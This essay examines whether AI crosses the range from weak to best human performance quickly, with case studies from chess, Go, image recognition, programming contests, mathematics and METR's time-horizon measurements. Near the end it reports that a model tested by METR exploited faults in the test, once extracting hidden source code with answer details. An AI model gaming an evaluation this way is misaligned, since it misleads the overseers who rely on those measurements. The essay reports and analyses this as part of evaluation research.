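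The evidence that people learn at equal rates is mostly everyday observation. Barnett later softened his claim, saying that people's learning rates are highly unequal but less so than their performance. One reader guessed that learning rates are actually the more unequal of the two, because expert plumbers are all about equally competent but the bright ones became experts faster. Barnett replied that plumbing, unlike chess, may have a low ceiling on skill.

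A participant in the 2023 discussion found a 1960s psychology paper that measured learning directly, by counting the trials animals and people needed to learn to pick the odd one out of a set of objects. Monkeys needed 1,470 trials, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best human group 138. The participant judged the 622-trial gap between the children and the best group comparable to the 710-trial gap between the monkeys and the children. As ratios, the human gap is much larger, since the children needed 5.5 times as many trials as the best group, while the monkeys needed less than twice as many as the children. But young children can't stand in for the weakest adult learners, so the result is better evidence of how learning changes as people grow up than of how much adults differ.

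Barnett's distinction matters for crossing time because AI may cross the two ranges at different times. He reports that AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, needed a hundred million games to reach Lee's level, while Lee had played about 50,000. AlphaGo was therefore still about 2,000 times less efficient than Lee at learning from games when it passed the best humans in competence.

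A commenter on Grace (2015), *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, raised the same worry using language models. Suppose developers train a model on general text and then train it further on questions about British history. The further training may greatly improve its answers, but that improvement shows the effect of special training, not how much general models differ from each other. Likewise, the gap between an ordinary chess player and Carlsen may come largely from practice. An AI that could learn as well as an ordinary person might then cross much of the range by practising, and a computer can practise day and night. If practice accounts for most of the range, the wide range of performance that Grace describes is compatible with a fast crossing.

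### What chess ratings measure

DragonGod claimed in the opening post that in many fields, from mathematics to the computer game StarCraft, the median practitioner is much closer to a beginner than to the best in the world. As evidence, DragonGod said that the median person could not have invented general relativity before 1920 or solved the great open problems of mathematics. A reader called this circular, because such examples come from the very top of human ability. Yudkowsky had made a similar complaint about measuring people by how often they had invented general relativity. DragonGod accepted the objection, but still thought that median people's contributions to research are closer to the weakest than to the best.

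Another participant argued that people can't differ by orders of magnitude, because all brains run on a similar small supply of energy and already use it efficiently. That may limit how much computation one brain does compared with another, but performance needn't be proportional to computation. The same participant estimated from IQ that the most intelligent person alive is only about twice as intelligent as the average. This calculation doesn't work, because psychologists set the average IQ at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of typical spread, at 15 for convenience. If they had chosen a standard deviation of 30, the same person would appear about three times as intelligent as the average.

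Chess is a better test because its ratings predict something we can observe. A win counts as one point, a draw as half a point and a loss as zero. In the Elo system, a player's expected score per game depends only on D, the player's rating minus the opponent's:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Two players with equal ratings each expect half a point. A player rated 400 points higher expects about 0.91 and the opponent about 0.09, a ratio of ten to one. Every further 400 points multiplies the ratio by ten.

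DragonGod claimed that the gap between Carlsen and the median human at chess is 10 to 1,000 times the gap between the median and a "dumb" human. In the argument that followed, participants rated a very weak player at roughly 0, the median player at about 1000, Carlsen at about 2850 and the chess program Stockfish at about 3620. Stockfish's rating is uncertain because programs earn their ratings mostly by playing each other, and nobody has carefully matched those ratings to human ones. The table compares the gaps in three ways.

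| Step | Elo points | Ratio of expected scores | Rise in expected score against a median player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very weak player to median | 1,000 | 316 to 1 | 49.7 percentage points |
| Median to Carlsen | 1,850 | 42,000 to 1 | 50.0 percentage points |
| Carlsen to Stockfish | 770 | 84 to 1 | 0.002 percentage points |

Measured by the ratios, the step from the median player to Carlsen is about 133 times as large as the step from the weak player to the median, which supports DragonGod's claim. Measured in Elo points, it is less than twice as large. Measured by score against a median player, the two steps are equal, and Stockfish's advantage over Carlsen disappears because both would win practically every game.

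DragonGod's main critic accepted the arithmetic but objected to treating ratios as distances on a scale, where the sizes of adjacent gaps should add up. Elo differences do add up, since the weak player is 1,000 points below the median and the median is 1,850 below Carlsen, which makes 2,850 in total, but ratios multiply. The critic observed that the upper gap, supposedly over a hundred times as large as the lower one, should have room for two copies of it. But two steps of 1,000 points above the median reach 3,000, which is past Carlsen.

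This is a good reason to prefer Elo points for a diagram. In Elo points, both the scale diagram and DragonGod's alternative look wrong for chess. The weak player, the median player, Carlsen and Stockfish are all well separated, and the human range covers nearly four fifths of the distance from the weak player to Stockfish.

Elo points still don't measure development effort. Grace noted that chess programs gained only 30 to 60 points each time their hardware doubled, but estimated that doubling a human brain might add roughly 300. Brain size has a correlation of about a third with intelligence, and its standard deviation is about 10%, so a brain of twice the normal size would be about seven standard deviations above average in size and a little over two in intelligence, which she equates to the 300 points. At 300 points per doubling, the 1,850 points between the median player and Carlsen would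 take about six doublings, or 70 times as much hardware. At 60 points per doubling, they would take 31, or about two billion times as much.

Grace calls her correlations problematic but suggestive. Nobody has a brain twice the normal size, so the estimate extends a weak trend far beyond the brain sizes it was based on. If the estimate were even roughly right, an AI that thought the way people do could cross the same range of chess ability with far less extra hardware than chess programs needed.

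### How much room there is above the best human

Stockfish is rated 770 points above Carlsen, so he could expect to score about 1.2 points in a hundred games against it. It is clearly possible to play chess better than the best human, but the rating doesn't show how much better than Stockfish a player could be. DragonGod thought that the best humans are closer to optimal play, given limited computing power, than to the median player. On the Elo scale this would be true if Stockfish were nearly optimal, since its lead over Carlsen is less than half of the 1,850 points between Carlsen and the median player.

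Draws make such a conclusion unreliable. A player who makes no serious mistakes can often draw against one who understands the game much better. Suppose a perfect player met a strong program, won one game in ten and drew the rest. The perfect player would score 55%, which corresponds to a lead of only 35 Elo points, however much better it understood the game. Ratings therefore bunch near the top of any game in which careful players can usually draw. One could instead measure how large a handicap the stronger player can give and still score half the points. The room left for improvement might then look much larger.

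Other tasks leave very different amounts of room above human performance. Noughts and crosses leaves none, because any careful adult can already play perfectly. Memory for digits leaves practically unlimited room. Branwen mentioned that most people can repeat only four or five digits backwards, while trained performers manage hundreds and a computer can store trillions. How widely people differ at a task doesn't determine how much room is left above them, since a wide human range can leave plenty and a narrow one very little.

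We also tend to pick tasks that make people look far apart. DragonGod's critic suggested that we call a mental task interesting when only some people can do it. We don't see tasks that everyone finds easy as tests of intelligence, and we rarely think of tasks that nobody can do. The tasks that come to mind therefore have a hardest step that Einstein could manage but the village idiot couldn't. They don't include tasks that only a superintelligence could do, which would reveal the room above Einstein.

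To compare the width of the human range with the room above it in general, we would need one scale for all kinds of minds. Grace wrote that we have no measure of performance that is meaningful across the whole space of possible minds. One could start by giving many tasks to people and AI systems, rating each task by how many people succeed at it, and rating each system by the hardest tasks it can usually do. This would work within the human range, but all tasks that no human can do would get the same rating, whether they are slightly or vastly beyond us.

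Elo ratings avoid that problem because programs can play each other, but most work isn't a contest with a winner. Outside games, one could rank the harder tasks by which AI systems succeed at them. That ranking would reflect what those systems find difficult, which may be quite different from what people find difficult. For example, multiplying two large numbers is hard for a person but trivial for a calculator.

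## What the scale diagram predicted, on three readings

Yudkowsky published the scale diagram in a post that *Seq Rerun: My Childhood Role Model* dates to 23 May 2008. Seventeen years later, people who had known the diagram for much of that time found they disagreed about what it had predicted. Some thought it forecast how quickly AI would get from the village idiot's level to Einstein's. Others thought it was about how much more intelligent than Einstein a mind could be, a separate claim that needs different evidence.

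### The 2025 exchange

In 2025 julianboolean_ wrote on the social network X that the biggest lesson of the last few years was that the chart with the tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein was "completely wrong". Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, partly out of "youthful idealism". But he added that this was one of the few subjects on which his peers had made a clear bet against him, and that he had won. He put the distance at less than 7% of AI's 75-year journey. He wrote that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two language models that OpenAI released in 2024.

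Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, took this up on LessWrong. He had long considered the small-gap claim the most obvious case of Yudkowsky and his colleagues being badly wrong about AI. He complained that they had never publicly faced up to the error, though the evidence against them had been building for eight years. He wanted to know why Yudkowsky had made the mistake, and whether correcting it changed Yudkowsky's opinion about the rest of the problem.

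Adam Scholl, another LessWrong user, asked what evidence Shlegeris meant. Scholl had understood the post to be about how much intelligence is possible, and to say that the familiar differences among people, or between people and animals, tell us little about how large such differences can get. Shlegeris agreed, called his own interpretation sloppy and withdrew it. But he noticed that Yudkowsky's tweets also seemed to be about time, and wondered whether Yudkowsky had misread his own post in the same way.

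Yudkowsky then told Shlegeris that he had nothing to take back. He had been admitting a mistake about how long AI would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein", and hadn't thought either of them was discussing the space above Einstein.

Scholl and Yudkowsky can both be right, because Scholl was describing the post's argument and Yudkowsky his own earlier expectations. Yudkowsky's admission is also limited by the word "apparently", which leaves open whether the AI systems of 2025 really had the general intelligence of a weak human mind. One commenter asked him why "apparently a village idiot" was a sensible description if what matters is whether a system has the abilities that let humanity change the world.

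Yudkowsky doesn't give the terms of the bet he won in his tweet. He may have meant his disagreement with Paul Christiano over how soon AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Two AI systems reached that standard in 2025, and a commenter who reread their debate counted this result in Yudkowsky's favour. If this was the bet, he won it because AI became good at mathematics sooner than Christiano expected. That is evidence about when AI reached a high level, but AI could have reached it early and still taken years to get there from a low level.

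The 7% is also hard to interpret. Seven percent of 75 years is about five years and three months, which would put the start of the crossing in 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3. If AI reached the village idiot's level only in 2024, the crossing had lasted about a year, or a little over 1% of AI's history. Yudkowsky did not claim that AI had reached Einstein's level, so in both cases the crossing was unfinished and its share could still grow.

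Measuring the crossing as a share of calendar time can also make it look easier than it was. If spending on AI had doubled every two years throughout the 75 years, for example, the last five years would account for 7% of the time but 82% of the money. On a line that measured money, the village idiot would be much closer to the beginning than to Einstein.

### Duration: a crossing in days

If the diagram is a forecast about duration, it predicts that AI will go from the weakest human level to the best in hours or days. The best support for this in Yudkowsky's 2008 writing is in his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, not in the post. There he imagined AI slowly passing the mouse and the chimp while people still thought of it as dumb, then going from below the village idiot to above Einstein in about a month. He didn't consider this exact scenario plausible, mainly because he expected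 self-improvement to make progress accelerate, but he clearly connected the small gap with a short time. His remark to Hanson about "weeks or hours" was about the length of a takeoff, not the time AI would take to cross the human range.

His readers did take him to be making a claim about time. One participant in the 2025 discussion, who had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), understood him to mean that AI would go from being almost useless for intellectual work to being able to overpower humanity within days, weeks or months. The participant also thought that many of the group's other predictions made sense only on that assumption. Scott Alexander once described a "hard takeoff" in which an AI is as smart as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February has proved the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, and started building a ring around the sun.

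In 2023 a LessWrong user applied the diagram to real models, counting GPT-2 (2019) as roughly a chimp and GPT-4 (2023) as somewhat above the village idiot. On that count, AI took about four years to get from chimp to village idiot. If the gap from village idiot to Einstein is a twentieth as long and AI keeps the same speed, crossing it should take about two and a half months. The user thought the diagram implied an Einstein-level AI within a year at most, and considered that very unlikely. More than two years after GPT-4, Yudkowsky was still describing AI as having only recently reached the village idiot.

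So if AI reached the village idiot's level by 2024, as Yudkowsky suggested, the forecast of hours or days was wrong, and so was a forecast of a month. A commenter objected that it was too soon to call the diagram a mistake. Until December 2024 the best language models barely reasoned, and eight months later two systems were winning gold at the Olympiad, so AI might pass Einstein within a couple of years. That would be quick for a technology, but still hundreds of times as long as one or two days.

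Another, more generous commenter would have counted ten more years, including a slump in AI research and two theoretical breakthroughs, as "damn close to a vertical curve". It would look that way on a graph of the history of life. But if ten years would confirm the forecast as well as ten days, a government can't use the forecast to decide what to prepare for.

A more serious objection is that AI hadn't reached the village idiot's level even by 2025. Someone of very low ability can still find the way across town, look after a dog and remember what happened last week. One participant thought AI was probably already better than the least capable therapists and tutors, but doubted that it could replace even the worst professional in many jobs that require long stretches of independent work. If the crossing starts only when AI can do everything a weak human mind can do, it may not have started,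 and nobody has yet tested how long it takes.

Some people draw that conclusion. One commenter argued that language models may lack something essential to human thought, and still expected AI to pass quickly from the village idiot to Einstein once developers build a system that has it. This position is consistent, but it means language models can't count as evidence for a fast crossing either. Its defenders should also say in advance which abilities will mark the start. Otherwise they could wait until AI surpasses Einstein and then decide that no earlier system had truly reached the village idiot, which would make any crossing look short.

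Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and the world economy had grown far more slowly than that. Scholl concluded that takeoff in this sense hadn't begun, so nobody had had much chance to observe whether it would be slow. Yudkowsky's admission about the human range therefore doesn't settle his argument with Christiano about takeoff.

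### Density: few minds in between

The diagram might instead be a claim about density, that so little of mind-space lies between the village idiot and Einstein that few AI systems would ever land there and stay. This reading is based on Yudkowsky's statement in *My Childhood Role Model* that the distance between the two is "tiny, in the space of brain designs". If the human range takes up 1% of the line and developers scatter 200 AI systems evenly along it, we should expect only two to fall in that range.

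By 2025, developers had released far more than two language models that seemed to fall somewhere between the village idiot and Einstein, and the best models had stayed in that range for a while. A commenter who otherwise defended the 2008 post said it could plausibly be wrong in two ways, about the number of such models and in its apparent forecast of how long AI would stay in that range.

Yudkowsky had already expressed some surprise about this in a 2023 interview, saying that GPT-4 was "hanging out for longer in a weird, near-human space" than he had been picturing. He said he had found it easier to imagine AI at the end of the process, with all the relevant abilities, than at a stage where it has only some of them. A LessWrong user had been surprised for a similar reason. A calculator multiplies vastly faster than any person but can't write poetry, so this user had expected a program like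 GPT-4 to be either useless or superintelligent, and hadn't thought it might work fairly well but be a bit lame.

However, developers start at the low end of the line and work upwards, so AI systems don't land on it at random. The number of systems in the human range is the number released each year multiplied by the years developers take to cross it. If they release 30 notable models a year, a five-year crossing will put 150 in the range and a two-day crossing will probably put none there, however narrow the range looks in the drawing. The large number of near-human models is therefore mostly a result of the slow crossing, and we shouldn't count it as separate evidence.

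Yudkowsky's sentence is also about the design of brains. Language models do certain tasks at a level between the village idiot and Einstein, but they aren't built like human brains. They have no hippocampus or cerebellum, so on the map diagram they would be outside the dot that contains all humans. The many language models with middling abilities therefore can't show that the dot is larger than Yudkowsky thought, though they do contradict the expectation that few AI systems would perform at a level between the two men.

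### Room above Einstein

Scholl's interpretation, that the range of intelligence above Einstein is far larger than the gap between him and the village idiot, fits the post best. Yudkowsky writes that a chimp couldn't tell the two men apart, and that our descendants may not see much of a difference either. He admires Einstein for doing physics with a brain adapted to hunting, and compares this to building the fastest car ever made entirely out of Jello. By that comparison, Einstein's work was a wonderful achievement for a human brain, but it doesn't show how intelligent a mind can be.

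As its title suggests, the post is mainly about role models rather than forecasting. Yudkowsky ends by warning readers that they will ask too little of themselves if their only ideals are dead scientists, who show only what someone has already accomplished. He thinks it helps to have at least one imaginary "galactic supermind" to compare with Einstein. This advice would be just as good if AI took a century to get from the village idiot to Einstein.

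Yudkowsky's chapter gives a physical argument for the same view. Signals in the fastest nerve fibres travel at about 150 metres a second, roughly half a millionth of the speed of light, and the fastest neurons fire about a thousand times a second. He concludes that a brain a million times as fast is physically possible and would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. This is a good reason to believe that minds could be much faster than ours. It doesn't show how much better a mind could be at choosing what to think about, or that anyone will be able to build such a machine soon.

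One participant in the 2025 discussion thought that machines could surpass humans only in speed, because a person with enough time and paper can carry out any step that a computer can. This is correct in theory, but the times involved make it almost irrelevant. A person performing one operation a second would need about 2.7 trillion years, some 200 times the age of the universe, to reproduce a single day's work by a computer that performs a million billion operations a second.

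Another participant doubted that speed is the only difference. To solve a hard problem, one usually needs a rough idea of the whole route before working out each step. Someone who can keep only a few steps in mind may never see the route, and working faster might only lead them to more dead ends. A mind that could hold hundreds of steps at once might find solutions we would never look for.

The years that language models have spent below Einstein's level are not evidence against any of this, because the time AI takes to reach his level doesn't affect how much room there is above it. The claim is untested in its general form, because measuring that room would require AI that is well beyond the best humans at a wide range of tasks, and something like a chess rating for general intelligence.

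Yudkowsky still relies on it. In September 2025, he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. According to the book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 1*, the first chapter discusses whether there is a practical ceiling on how smart something can get. The book's warning depends on that ceiling being well above us, because an AI not much more capable than a person would be far easier to stop. The warning would still hold if the village idiot and Einstein were far apart, since a superintelligence would be just as dangerous if AI took a long time to cross the gap. The delay would mainly give people more time to act.

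### Similar models and a single axis

The commenter who defended the post also thought the diagram had been right about AI design. The best language models of 2025 differed from second- and third-tier models in various refinements, but had broadly the same architecture and training. The commenter compared Meta's Llama 4 to the village idiot and OpenAI's GPT-5 to Einstein. Yudkowsky had written that the two men might differ only by "engine tweaks", and the same seems true of the two models. The commenter guessed that such similar and unspecialised systems would have surprised Robin Hanson in 2008.

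This is a fair point in favour of the diagram, but if developers needed years to get from the weaker design to the stronger one, the delay is evidence against a fast crossing. The analogy also works less well further down the scale. The commenter compared a small model with four billion parameters to the chimp, which on Yudkowsky's diagram should be much further from both men in design than they are from each other. But small and large language models are usually both transformers, and differ mostly in size and training.

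The same commenter predicted from the diagram that the chips and power developers used for the best models of 2025 should be enough to train and run a superintelligence, if someone finds the right design. The analogy was with Einstein, whose brain wasn't much larger than anyone else's and didn't need much more energy. The commenter contrasted this prediction with forecasts that extrapolate from past growth in computing power, which suggest that better AI will mostly need more chips. As evidence, the commenter pointed out that developers could already train a model as good as GPT-4 with far fewer resources than the original had taken. This shows that better methods can greatly reduce the resources needed to reach a known level, but they may not do the same for superintelligence, and the prediction will remain open until someone builds one.

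Other critics rejected the single scale itself. When a participant posted Tim Urban's 2015 graph as a summary of how people had understood Yudkowsky, someone replied that the label "intelligence" on the vertical axis had aged worst, because it was becoming harder to see intelligence as a single real quantity. The uneven abilities of language models had made this difficulty obvious.

In the 2023 discussion, a commenter said that GPT-4 was far below the village idiot at most of what he uses his brain for, such as making long-term plans and steering a floppy body through a complicated world. The user who started the discussion compared this to calling a dolphin less intelligent than a squirrel because it is worse at climbing trees. Both comparisons depend on which tasks are chosen, and the diagram doesn't specify any.

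A single axis may work well enough for people, since someone who is good at one mental task tends to be good at others. A critic in the 2025 discussion thought this tendency is easy to exaggerate, since some Nobel Prize winners go on to promote foolish theories outside their own field. The critic also pointed to experiments in which human infants differ from chimpanzees less in general problem-solving than in how eagerly they copy others. If so, part of the distance between the chimp and the village idiot on the diagram may reflect a talent for learning from other people.

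These examples make it risky to infer an AI's ability on other tasks from its score on one kind, though they don't show that general intelligence is an illusion. A physicist with silly opinions about medicine may still learn medicine faster than most people. Until someone finds a scale that works for both people and machines, we can test claims about crossing time only one task at a time.

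## How long machines have taken to go from weak to best human performance

To time how long machines took to go from weak to best human performance on a task, we need a measure of each level and the dates when machines first reached them. Few tasks have all of this, partly because researchers often test machines only against experts. That practice was one reason why *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, which compared machines and people in five areas, ended up describing how the two differ instead of measuring the gap. For many tasks, we therefore know fairly well when machines matched the best people but are unsure when they reached the level of weak performers.

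### Games

Chess has the longest record. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) reports that programs took 49 years to cross that range, from 1957 to 2006. The first complete chess program, in 1957, had a rating of about 800, which is a beginner's level. In 2006, Rybka 1.2 reached 2902, while Garry Kasparov, the highest-rated human, was at 2851. An older AI Impacts estimate was that programs took roughly forty years to climb from about 1300 to 2800.

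The start and end dates can both be disputed. The 1957 rating comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec that gives no source, and another unsourced graph puts a machine above 1000 around 1950. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, nine years before Rybka's rating passed his, but winning one match doesn't show that it was the stronger player overall. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* uses only the yearly rating list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association. The best program on that list had 1631 points in 1984, a little more than the 1500 that AI Impacts quotes for an average player, and the list's leader passed the best humans by 2005. The time taken can therefore be put at 21 years or 49, depending mainly on the level of play chosen as the starting point.

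Draughts took about as long. In 1956 the computer scientist Arthur Samuel demonstrated a program on television, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) treats the demonstration as weak evidence that the program could play at beginner level. In 1994 the program Chinook drew six games against the world champion, Marion Tinsley, which shows only that it had come close to his level. Tinsley then withdrew because he had cancer, and Chinook took the title. The time from 1956 to 1994 is 38 years, or 33 if programs reached beginner level only in 1961. An earlier estimate started from a 1952 program that could challenge a respectable amateur, which gives 42 years.

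The first Go program dates from 1968. Early programs rarely entered tournaments and so had no ratings, but Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, infers that programs were better than beginners by 1987. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017, so the crossing took more than 30 years. Programs had taken about 25 years to cover most of the range before AlphaGo covered the rest. A reader of *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* who played both chess and Go well thought that chess programs improved steadily because they depended on how many moves ahead a processor could search, while progress in Go had to wait for better algorithms. According to Grace, the crossing in backgammon took about two decades.

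Progress in the computer game StarCraft is harder to date. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, says, based on conversations with people who write StarCraft programs, that a program could beat a beginner as early as 1998, when the game came out. In December 2018 DeepMind's AlphaStar won five games to nil against a professional known as MaNa, who had finished about 13th in that year's championship circuit. The two dates are 20 years apart, but AlphaStar was playing the game's sequel.

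MaNa wasn't the best player in the world either, and many observers thought AlphaStar had won by controlling the game faster and more accurately than any human can. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, thought this was mostly right. DeepMind then limited the program to 22 actions every five seconds and made it move its view around the map as people do. This version outperformed 99.8% of players, according to Gamepressure's *AI Among Top StarCraft 2 Players*, so under fairer conditions AlphaStar had not yet passed the best humans.

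### Quizzes, photographs and eye scans

AI Impacts warned that most of its cases were board games and that other tasks might behave differently. The quiz show *Jeopardy!* is one of the few exceptions on its original list. IBM's Watson took two or three years to get from the level of the weaker champions to beating Ken Jennings, one of the best, in 2011. Nobody recorded how long quiz programs took to get from beginner to champion. AI Impacts guessed that this took at least four times as long and suggested a minimum of a decade for the whole range. But the guess relies on what happened in other games, so it isn't evidence that quizzes behave like them.

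Machines crossed the range of human performance much faster in recognising photographs, taking three years. In the ImageNet test, a player sees a picture and gets five guesses at which of 1,000 categories it belongs to. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five people from the group and its circle of friends took the test and scored between 74% and 89%, with a median of 81%. A neural network called AlexNet scored 84.7% in 2012. The top of the human range was 94.9%, scored by the better of two people who had studied the categories. Another network passed that score in 2015.

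Seven people are a small sample for estimating the human range, and the test itself may have been misleading. Karlsson, in *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition*, points out that someone who loses marks for not knowing a dog's breed can still see that it's a dog, while a network might mistake the dog for a rug. Karlsson cites a later study that accepted more than one label for a picture and scored broad categories separately from fine ones. By that standard, the best network scored 95%, below the median person's 99%. AIhub's *Image recognition accuracy* (2024) also reports that people outperform these networks in real applications, even where the networks do well on standard image datasets.

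Doctors use photographs to diagnose diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. A good diagnostician needs high sensitivity (the share of diseased eyes caught) and high specificity (the share of healthy eyes cleared). Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* reports that eye specialists average 82% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The first program, in 1996, had 88.4% sensitivity and 83.5% specificity, so it caught more disease than the specialists but raised many more false alarms. In 2016 a Google system reached 97.5% and 93.4%, about level with eight specialists.

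Johnson puts the crossing at about ten years, though these dates are twenty years apart. Either period covers only the top of the human range, because the first program already performed close to the specialists' level. Results got worse outside the laboratory. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a comparison of seven systems on 311,604 images from 23,724 American veterans. Their sensitivities ranged from 51% to 86%, and most did no better than human graders.

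AI Impacts last updated its list of these cases, *Range of human performance*, in October 2022, so none of them involves the large language models that came into wide use afterwards.

### Programming contests

Programming contests can score people and machines on the same terms, because a computer tests the programs they submit. The contest website Codeforces rates its contestants much as chess rates players. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) gave that model a rating of 392, in the bottom 5% of contestants. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) put GPT-4o at 808, o1 at 1673 and o3 at 2724, which is better than 99.8% of contestants. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, less than two years after the GPT-4 report.

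DeepMind's AlphaCode, a system built for programming contests, matched weak contestants before GPT-4 did. It ranked near the middle of the field in early 2022, so the time for AI as a whole has to be counted from then or earlier.

When AI overtook the best human contestants in programming depends on the contest. At the 2025 World Finals of the ICPC, a contest for university teams, OpenAI reported that its system had solved all twelve problems, while the best human team solved eleven. In the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), which is for school students, AI did not outscore the best contestant until 2026. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes a test during that year's contest, with the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the students had. The AI system scored 535.4 points out of 600, against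 498.27 for the best student and 361.12 for a gold medal. Ginsburg knows of no earlier case of an AI outscoring the best contestant on an IOI problem set. The best adult programmers might have done better than the students, so even this result may not mark the top of the human range.

Both results came about four years after AlphaCode. Individual projects can make large gains much faster. Ginsburg started with a small model that scored 130 points on the 2025 IOI problems. Further training on selected problems raised its score to 291. Having the model write many solutions, test them and revise them raised the score to 468, above the gold-medal cutoff of 438.3. Ginsburg could move this fast partly because other developers had already worked out how to train such models.

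### Mathematics

For school-level mathematics we have a rough human range. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) published 12,500 problems from school competitions and tested people on some of them. A computer science doctoral student who didn't especially like mathematics got about 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. The best language model at the time got 7%. Google's Minerva reached about 50% in June 2022, and OpenAI's o1 reached about 95% on a sample of 500 problems in September 2024.

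AI therefore went from scoring below that student to scoring above the medallist in a little over two years. But the student was stronger than many adults, who would get almost none of these problems right. If 7% counts as weak human performance, AI reached that level by 2021 and took more than three years to pass the medallist. Some of the improvement may also have come from memorization, because the problems and their answers were on the internet, where developers collect training text.

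The Olympiad sets new problems every year, which removes most of that worry. In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems together earned 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold, though they took up to three days on a problem and students get two sessions of four and a half hours. AI systems earned gold-medal scores in 2025. In July 2026 one earned a perfect score, which only a small group of students manages each year, according to the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT's *Dirbtinis intelektas pasiekė 100 proc. rezultatą prestižinėje matematikos olimpiadoje* (2026). AI thus went from silver to level with the best in two years, but a silver medallist is already far better at mathematics than nearly everyone, so these two years cover only a small part of the range, at the top.

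FrontierMath Tier 4, from the institute Epoch AI, is a set of research-level math problems beyond Olympiad level. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), from the technology outlet QbitAI, reports that the best AI system solved about 5% of them when the test came out in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved before.

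Those two scores come from different versions of the test. The first had 50 problems. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected set of 43, after finding errors in 42% of the problems across all tiers of FrontierMath. Errors can lower a system's score if the answer key rejects correct answers. But even if the key had rejected 42% of the correct answers in 2025, the true score then would have been about 9%, so the correction explains very little of the rise. A more important limitation is that the scores aren't tied to weak or best human performance, so they show rapid progress on very hard problems but not how long AI takes to get from one human level to the other.

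Unsolved problems have no answer key. In September 2026 OpenAI said that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven "Millennium Problems" in mathematics, which concerns whether the standard equations for the motion of fluids can break down. According to WSVN's *OpenAI says it has solved one of math's 'Millennium Problems'*, the model took 88 hours and used as many as 10,000 AI agents. If all of them had run the whole time, they would have done 880,000 hours of work, which would take one agent about a century of working day and night. OpenAI published the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

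Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, had been working on the same problem and were preparing to announce results they had reached with several language models, including OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI began its own attempt after hearing a rumour that someone had solved a Millennium Problem. Buckmaster made no accusation, and OpenAI denies having seen the pair's work before they published it, though the company can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models.

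A checked proof would establish that the result is correct, but not how far ahead the machine was. If Buckmaster and Alpöge had nearly the same result, then AI working alone had roughly caught up with experts who used AI, and no one knows how either would compare with experts working without AI.

### The length of software tasks

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures AI progress on software tasks by how long the tasks take skilled people. Its staff time people on a large set of tasks and have a model attempt the same tasks. They then fit a curve to the model's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer, and find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. They call this length the 50% time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take an expert an hour.

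*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method and applied it to 11 models released between 2019 and 2025. Their horizons doubled about every seven months. METR later put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026. The horizon therefore grew at least 274-fold in three years, doubling every 4.4 months or faster.

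The recent values are very uncertain. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable on that set of tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the set contains few very long tasks and that the figures for how long humans take on many of those are guesses. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. At one doubling every four months, that interval spans about 15 months of progress. Cotra still thought progress had been surprisingly fast. In January 2026 she had expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, and by early March models had already reached about half that.

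Cheating adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes exploited faults in the test, in one case extracting hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR detected this more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts.

METR updated its tests in November 2026 with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that need judgement. For example, METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, and the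 models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A time horizon isn't a crossing time, because it measures the length of tasks rather than how well weak and strong programmers do them. A poor programmer might never finish a task that takes an expert an hour, and a good one might finish a task of several weeks almost every time. To calculate a crossing time from horizons, METR would need to measure the horizons of weak and excellent programmers in the same way.

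### Many tests on one scale

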